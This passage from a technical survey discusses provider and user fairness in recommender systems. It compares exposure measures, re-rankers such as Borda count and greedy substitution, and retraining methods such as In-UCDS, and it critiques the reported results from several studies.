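Some services recommend bundles, such as playlists, outfits or lists of books. Treating bundles fairly may not help the people who made the items in them. An unpopular playlist can consist entirely of hit songs, and promoting such a playlist gives more exposure to artists who already have plenty.

In *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the exposure of both bundles and individual items for four recommenders on three datasets. They divided each bundle's exposure equally among its items, so each song in a ten-song bundle with an exposure of 0.9 received 0.09. They did not test any re-rankers.

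On the NetEase playlist data, CrossCBR came closest of the four recommenders to giving popular and unpopular playlists equal average exposure, but by the same measure it was the least fair to individual songs. BunCa was the least fair to playlists and the second fairest to songs. A re-ranker that measured fairness only for playlists could therefore make recommendations less fair to little-known artists.

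The measures also gave conflicting results. For the items in iFashion's outfits, ranking the recommenders by equality of total exposure gave exactly the reverse order of ranking them by equality of average exposure per item. This can happen when the unpopular group is large and already has more than half of the total exposure. Giving it more exposure then brings the groups' averages closer together but pushes their totals further apart.

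Nguyen and colleagues also found that, by some measures, users who mostly chose whole bundles received fairer recommendations than those who mostly chose single items. Results from one kind of customer may therefore not apply to another.

### Exposure by merit, with real users

Giving providers equal exposure greatly lowers recommendation quality when some providers' items suit users much better than others'. Allocating exposure by merit usually lowers quality less, because better items still get more exposure. However, a recommender can only estimate merit.

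Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, build this doubt into the definition of fairness. Suppose two products have average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8, from ten reviews each. An ordinary ranking always puts the first product on top, although the evidence that it is better is weak. If the chance that it is better is 55%, a fair ranking puts it on top 55% of the time. More generally, for every item and every k,

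$$P(\text{ranked in the top }k)\ \ge\ \phi\,P(\text{truly among the best }k).$$

The operator sets φ between 0 (no fairness requirement) and 1 (full fairness). To achieve full fairness, the system draws a merit value for each item at random, according to how likely each value is given the evidence, and sorts the items by these values. It makes new draws for every ranking.

On MovieLens, full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. The loss is small because the method mostly reorders films whose relative quality is unclear from the evidence. It helps a provider much less when the model confidently, and perhaps wrongly, rates that provider's items as poor.

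Singh and colleagues then ran a randomised test at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. Attendees who chose to use their system got a personal ranking of the conference papers. The control group's rankings ordered papers by estimated relevance, which was based largely on the words each paper shared with the user's own publications. The other group got fair rankings based on random draws around the same estimates.

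Papers received more randomness when their best match with any reader was weaker. On a scale where 1 was a very strong match, the randomness had a standard deviation of 0.1 for a paper whose best match was 0.9, and 0.3 for one whose best match was 0.5. The researchers reasoned that every paper must interest somebody because reviewers had accepted it, so a low score for every reader was a sign that the system did not know who would be interested.

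Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system. The results were:

| | Standard ranking | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 213 | 248 |
| Gini index of paper exposure | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages viewed per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

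The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. None of the differences in users' behaviour was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to make users much worse off.

The test was too small to rule out a substantial loss for users. Users shown the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, although they made more bookmarks. 41% of them read at least one abstract, compared with 43% of users shown the standard ranking. By a standard calculation, that difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 7. LinkedIn's test of representative rankings, with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, is much stronger evidence that users can tolerate re-ranking, although it involved searches for people.

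The conference was also an easy setting because users looked through about 54 papers on average, so even papers far down the list got some attention. In a shop that shows ten items, customers still wouldn't see a product that moved from 40th place to 20th.

### Exposure by need

Equal exposure can leave providers with very unequal benefits. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that providers also care about sales, and that they value exposure and sales differently. A new brand may mainly want people to notice it, while an established one wants buyers. They define a provider's expected gain as

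$$G=\sum_{i} p_i\,(v_e+r_i v_b),$$

where the sum covers all of the provider's recommended items, $p_i$ is the chance that the user looks at the item, and $r_i$ is the chance that a user who looks will buy it. The provider gains $v_e$ from each look and $v_b$ from each purchase. Each provider also has a target gain, and a ranking is equitable if all providers reach the same fraction of their targets.

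Suppose two sellers have the same target, and each assigns a value of 10 to a look and 100 to a purchase. Half of the people who look at seller A's product buy it, compared with a tenth for seller B. A look is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B. The table shows how different rules would divide 100 looks.

| Rule | Looks for A | Looks for B | Expected purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 100 | 0 | 50 |
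| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 83 | 17 | 43 |
| Equal exposure | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Equal gain | 25 | 75 | 20 |

The fairness rule reduces purchases by 13%, 40% or 60%, depending on which standard of fairness it uses. Merit and need conflict here, since B needs more exposure when fewer people want its product. But if A's target were three times B's, equal exposure would also be equitable.

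Tu and colleagues tested this idea on four datasets with lists of five items. They measured unfairness as the average squared mismatch between pairs of providers. On Amazon musical instruments, the ordinary lists scored 138,000. FairCo, a method that pursues exposure in proportion to relevance, reduced this to 4,020. When the researchers changed FairCo's objective to equitable gain, the score fell to 0.285. Squaring exaggerates the difference, but the square roots, 63 and 0.5, are still far apart, so lists that are fair by exposure can be very unfair when judged by need.

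The researchers' own method, EquityRank, sorts items by relevance plus a bonus. The bonus is larger the further a provider is behind its target and the more the provider would gain from the item. EquityRank kept more relevance than the adapted FairCo when the fairness requirement was very strict. However, the tests used NeuMF's scores as the true relevance, so they did not measure how much held-out accuracy was lost.

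Tu and colleagues also invented the providers' needs. They had no such information from a real platform, so they drew the value of a look, the value of a purchase and the target for each provider at random. A real operator would have to ask providers, who would have good reason to exaggerate. Tu and colleagues suggest negotiating the targets, and mention that sellers who pay higher promotional fees could expect higher returns. Under that arrangement, a rule meant to meet providers' needs could favour the providers with the most money.

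## How do re-rankers compare with each other and with retrained models?

A re-ranker that lowers NDCG by 2% is not necessarily better than one that lowers it by 20%, because it may have changed the lists less. To compare them, a researcher needs accuracy and fairness results for each at several settings, and a fairness measure that responds to the relevant factors.

### Why one setting cannot rank two methods

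Suppose a researcher runs two re-rankers, P and Q, on the same candidates, each at three strengths. The numbers are invented. A lower Gini index means more equal exposure.

| Re-ranker and strength | NDCG@10 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| P, light | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| P, medium | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| P, strong | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Q, light | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Q, medium | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Q, strong | 0.32 | 0.40 |

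One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. P's light setting dominates Q's because it is more accurate and spreads exposure just as evenly. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, which here are P light, P medium and Q strong.

P is the better choice for an operator who can accept a Gini index of 0.50, and Q is better for one who needs 0.40. Which method came out ahead in an experiment with a single limit ε would therefore depend on the limit chosen.

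Giving both methods the same penalty weight is even less informative, since the effect of a weight depends on scale. A weight of 0.2 might be a light setting for P and a strong one for Q. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the test could not show whether Q is a worse method or just had a stronger setting.

Researchers can hold either accuracy or fairness fixed when they compare methods, as Liu and Burke did when they chose weights that lowered NDCG by 5%. This makes the comparison even at that level, but the methods may rank differently at other levels.

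### What the Gini index leaves out

For the exposures of n items or providers, sorted so that $x_1$ is the smallest and $x_n$ the largest, the Gini index is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,x_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}.$$

In the three-user example, the ordinary lists show A and B three times each and never show C or D, so G is 0.5. With two places for small providers, A appears three times and the other items once each, which lowers G to 0.25.

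The highest possible value in this example is 0.5, because every list has two different items and so no single item can take all the exposure. For lists of K items and a plain count of exposure, the maximum is (n − K)/n. Only some studies rescale the index so that the most unequal lists possible score 1, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

The index also ignores whether anyone wants the recommended items, so random lists would score very well. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one model's rankings at places 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on down to 5 to 9. Accuracy generally fell and fairness improved. An operator can therefore improve its score on this kind of measure just by withholding each user's best matches.

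### Joint measures of fairness and relevance

Several researchers have tried to solve this problem with a single score that compares each item's exposure with its relevance. One such score, inequity of amortized attention (IAA), builds on the idea behind *Equity of Attention*. For one set of lists, it is

$$\text{IAA}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|e_{ui}-r_{ui}\right|,$$

where m is the number of users. The exposure $e_{ui}$ is 1 for the first item in user u's list, falls in equal steps to 0 for the last, and is 0 for items outside the list. The relevance $r_{ui}$ is 1 if the user wants the item and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

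The problem is that most items are neither recommended nor relevant, so they add nothing to the sum but still count in the average. If a catalogue has 10,000 items and each user wants ten, a list of ten useless items has 5 units of undeserved exposure and misses 10 units of relevance, so its IAA is 15/10,000 = 0.0015. A list of exactly the right ten items scores 0.0005. Both scores look almost perfect on a scale from 0 to 1. In a catalogue of 100 items, the same useless list would score 0.15.

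Rampisela and colleagues found this problem in an experiment of the same size. They started by giving every user the same ten items, which were relevant to only one user, and gradually replaced them with relevant items that no other user received. Ordinary measures of accuracy and fairness moved from their worst values to their best. Five of the nine joint measures, including IAA, stayed between 0 and 0.0015 throughout. Two versions of another measure, which compares pairs of items, got worse as the lists improved.

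The joint measures also contradicted each other on real data. Across four datasets, three of the nine mostly agreed with accuracy measures, four mostly with exposure measures, and two followed no consistent pattern. Rampisela and colleagues therefore advise measuring relevance and fairness separately. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* adds that researchers often propose and reuse fairness measures without analysing their robustness.

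### Fairness between individual users

Measures of fairness between individual users have a different fault. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but the standard deviation of accuracy across users does not depend on which users are similar. An older measure, UF, does compare similar users, but it measures whether they get similar items, not whether the items suit them. Different lists for two similar users would count as unfair even if both users loved what they got.

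Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, combine the two considerations in a measure called pairwise user unfairness (PUF). It averages the difference in accuracy over all pairs of users, with more weight on similar pairs:

$$\text{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'}\text{sim}(u,u')\,\left|S(u)-S(u')\right|.$$

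S(u) is the accuracy of user u's list, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, calculated from past choices. (The printed formula counts every pair twice, which would double the average that the text describes.)

Suppose users 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, and user 3 has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The table shows each user's precision in two cases.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Standard deviation | PUF |
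|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 3 gets a useless list | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| User 2 gets a useless list | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The standard deviation is the same in both cases, but PUF is five times as high when one of two similar users gets the useless list.

In a test on four datasets, Rampisela and colleagues gave perfect lists to some users and useless ones to the rest, then increased the share with useless lists. Unfairness should peak when about half the users have useless lists, and PUF and the standard deviation both peaked there. UF hardly changed, and the Gini index of users' accuracy kept rising as accuracy fell.

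However, PUF is a poor measure of the gap between active and inactive users. One of the similarities used in the tests, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items two users share by the number that either has chosen. If one user has chosen five items and another 200, their similarity is at most 5/200, or 0.025, so even a huge difference in accuracy between them barely affects PUF. This follows from the definition of individual fairness, which doesn't require equal treatment for dissimilar users. A re-ranker could therefore close the user gap with almost no effect on PUF.

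A low PUF can also result from serving everyone badly. On a MovieLens dataset with about 5.4 million interactions, MultiVAE had the best PUF but the lowest NDCG of the seven models tested, at 0.119. The others ranged from 0.150 to 0.169.

### Distance to the Pareto frontier

If accuracy and fairness are scored separately, someone still has to choose between a more accurate result and a fairer one. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, instead measure how far each result is from a good compromise. They use Oracle2Fair, the greedy replacement procedure, to trace an approximate frontier from the relevance labels, then pick a reference point on it. With equal weight on accuracy and fairness, this point is halfway along the frontier's length. The result with the shortest straight-line distance to the reference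 point ranks best.

Oracle2Fair is a heuristic, so its frontier could be wrong. The researchers checked it on 100 samples from each of six datasets. Each sample had two to five users and at most five items, which was small enough for a computer to try every set of lists. For every dataset, the heuristic found only points on the true frontier in at least 93% of samples, and most of its errors were small. Greedy replacement could still do worse on a full catalogue.

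The study also compared the distance with a plain average of the accuracy and fairness scores. For 16 combinations of base model and re-ranker on each dataset, the two measures gave different winners in 29% of cases. With artificial lists that covered the full range of accuracy, the winners differed in 74% of cases. This is probably because the average depends mostly on whichever score varies more. Existing joint measures did not reliably match the distance either.

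The researchers used their own method as the standard, so disagreement alone does not prove that the average is wrong. Their results also depend on using straight-line distance. When they instead added the differences in accuracy and fairness, the rankings were identical to those from the plain average.

Ranking by distance can even put a dominated result above one on the frontier. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from accuracy 1 and fairness 0 to accuracy 0 and fairness 1, with its midpoint at 0.5 on both. A re-ranker with accuracy 0.3 and fairness 0.7 is on the frontier, at a distance of 0.28 from the midpoint. Another with the same accuracy but fairness of only 0.5 is closer, at 0.20, although it is less fair. An evaluator should therefore remove dominated results before calculating distances.

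The frontier also assumes that users' later choices are known and that any item in the catalogue can be recommended. A re-ranker's results may be far from the frontier because the base model is weak or the candidate lists are short, and no re-ranker could overcome either problem.

### Borda count, CombMNZ and greedy substitution

The same study compared three learning-free re-rankers, each of which chose ten items from the top 25:

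- Borda count merges two rankings of each user's candidates, one by preference and one by how rarely they appear in other users' lists.
- CombMNZ adds a rescaled preference score to a rescaled rarity score. It multiplies the sum by the number of the two rankings that place the item near the top.
- Greedy substitution considers all users' lists together. It pairs the most recommended items with the least recommended ones and makes the swaps that lower preference least, up to a quarter of all places.

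The fall in NDCG from 0.496 to 0.336 mentioned in the first section comes from Jester, a dataset in which 63,724 people rated 100 jokes. The table shows this fall alongside the changes in exposure, as well as results from Last.fm. The base model is a nearest-neighbour method for Jester and a neural network called NCL for Last.fm.

| Re-ranker | Jester, NDCG | Jester, Gini | Last.fm, NDCG | Last.fm, Gini |
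|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.687 | 0.261 | 0.872 |
| Borda count | 0.336 | 0.502 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| CombMNZ | 0.189 | 0.595 | 0.115 | 0.728 |
| Greedy substitution | 0.496 | 0.685 | 0.252 | 0.840 |

Greedy substitution preserved accuracy on Jester because it changed almost nothing. Only the top and bottom 5% of items were candidates for a swap, which probably left very few in a catalogue of 100 jokes. On Last.fm it changed more, and NDCG still fell by only 3%. Borda count lowered the Gini index about four times as much there, but reduced NDCG by 35%.

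CombMNZ is the weakest of the three on Jester, where Borda count dominates it. On Last.fm, CombMNZ made exposure slightly more even than Borda count did but lost much more accuracy. Across the six datasets and four base models, Borda count had the higher NDCG in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The choice between Borda count and greedy substitution is less clear. Rampisela and colleagues compared them using the nearest-neighbour model on Jester. When they measured fairness by the Gini index, Borda count came closest to the reference point, with a distance of 0.818 against 0.835 for greedy substitution. When they used entropy, another measure of how evenly the lists spread exposure, greedy substitution came closest at 0.578, against 0.579 for the original lists and 0.673 for Borda count.

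A measure that doesn't count how often items appear would have missed most of the differences between these results. Coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, was 100% in 15 of the 16 Jester results, but the Gini index of those 15 ranged from 0.467 to 0.735.

These results also come from only one setting of each method. Greedy substitution left exposure less even than Borda count, with a higher Gini index in all 24 comparisons, so the tests do not show which method would be more accurate if both made exposure equally even. The natural next step would be to test a stronger version of greedy substitution, with more items eligible for swaps.

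### Retraining instead of re-ranking

In-UCDS is a training method designed to help inactive users. It groups each inactive user with similar active users, then adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the vectors that represent them in the model. This way, an inactive user can benefit from what the model has learned about active users with similar tastes.

In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier tests of In-UCDS and compared it directly with the 2021 re-ranker of Li and colleagues. They used four base models on three datasets and defined active users as the top 5% by number of interactions. The table gives NDCG@10 for NeuMF. Each cell lists active users first, then everyone else.

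| Data | Original | Re-ranked | In-UCDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions | 0.4078, 0.3654 | 0.4045, 0.3733 | 0.4213, 0.4155 |
| MovieLens | 0.6112, 0.5365 | 0.5800, 0.5428 | 0.5455, 0.5760 |
| Gowalla | 0.4516, 0.3364 | 0.4379, 0.3398 | 0.4139, 0.4136 |

The re-ranker lowered active users' NDCG in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and raised other users' NDCG in nine. In-UCDS raised other users' NDCG in all 12, always by more than the re-ranker did, and also raised active users' NDCG in seven. This is an advantage over the re-ranker, which narrows the gap between the two groups partly by making active users' lists worse.

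The published table contains errors, though. With PMF on Epinions, the original averages for the two groups differ by 0.0825, but the table gives a gap of 0.0128. In some rows the overall average is lower than the averages of both groups, which is impossible. When the gaps are recalculated from the group averages, In-UCDS has a smaller gap than the re-ranker in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 in the printed figures. The main result still holds, but researchers who did not design the method need to confirm it. Each test also ranked one relevant item against only 99 others, and the paper does not specify what information the re-ranker had about relevance.

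Retraining for fairness does not always beat re-ranking. Liu and colleagues also tested S-DRO, which trains the model to improve results for the worst-served users. Judged by the group averages, the re-ranker had a smaller gap than S-DRO in 10 of the 12 cases, and its overall NDCG was higher in 7, lower in 4 and equal in 1.

Much of In-UCDS's benefit may come simply from learning from similar users. A simpler version pairs each inactive user with the active users who share the most items. With NeuMF, it raised overall NDCG on Epinions from 0.3671 to 0.4031, compared with 0.4147 for the full method. On MovieLens, the simpler version was more accurate than the full one (0.5876 against 0.5740) but left a larger gap between active and inactive users. On Gowalla, the full method was clearly better.

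### Re-rankers that learn

An operator who cannot retrain the base model can still train a re-ranker. In their 2023 survey, Jin and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues as an example, and they consider trained re-rankers better at removing bias than learning-free ones.

The direct comparison by Gupta and colleagues only partly supports that general judgement, since fixed rules beat their trained policy on unaltered real data. A trained re-ranker is also less convenient than a fixed rule, since changing the fairness rule may require training it again. It makes most sense when a fixed rule repeatedly fails in a way that past data could help to predict.

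### Combining changes at several stages

Operators do not have to choose between a better model and a re-ranker. The Last.fm results from Rampisela and colleagues show how the two can work together:

| Base model and re-ranker | NDCG | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, none | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| Nearest neighbour, Borda count | 0.181 | 0.810 |
| MultiVAE, none | 0.247 | 0.839 |
| MultiVAE, greedy substitution | 0.235 | 0.803 |

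Changing the base model from nearest neighbour to MultiVAE made exposure more even without reducing accuracy. Adding greedy substitution to MultiVAE gave more even exposure and higher accuracy than applying Borda count to the nearest-neighbour lists. An operator should therefore compare several ordinary models before applying heavy re-ranking to one of them.

Changing the training data can also help. Mansoury and colleagues found that corrected ratings allow much shorter candidate lists, which matters most to a shop that must respond to each visitor quickly. For fairness between users, the case for combining methods is still mostly theoretical. Liu and colleagues tested In-UCDS and the re-ranker only as alternatives, so their results do not show whether re-ranking the improved model's lists would narrow the remaining gap or only reduce accuracy for active users.
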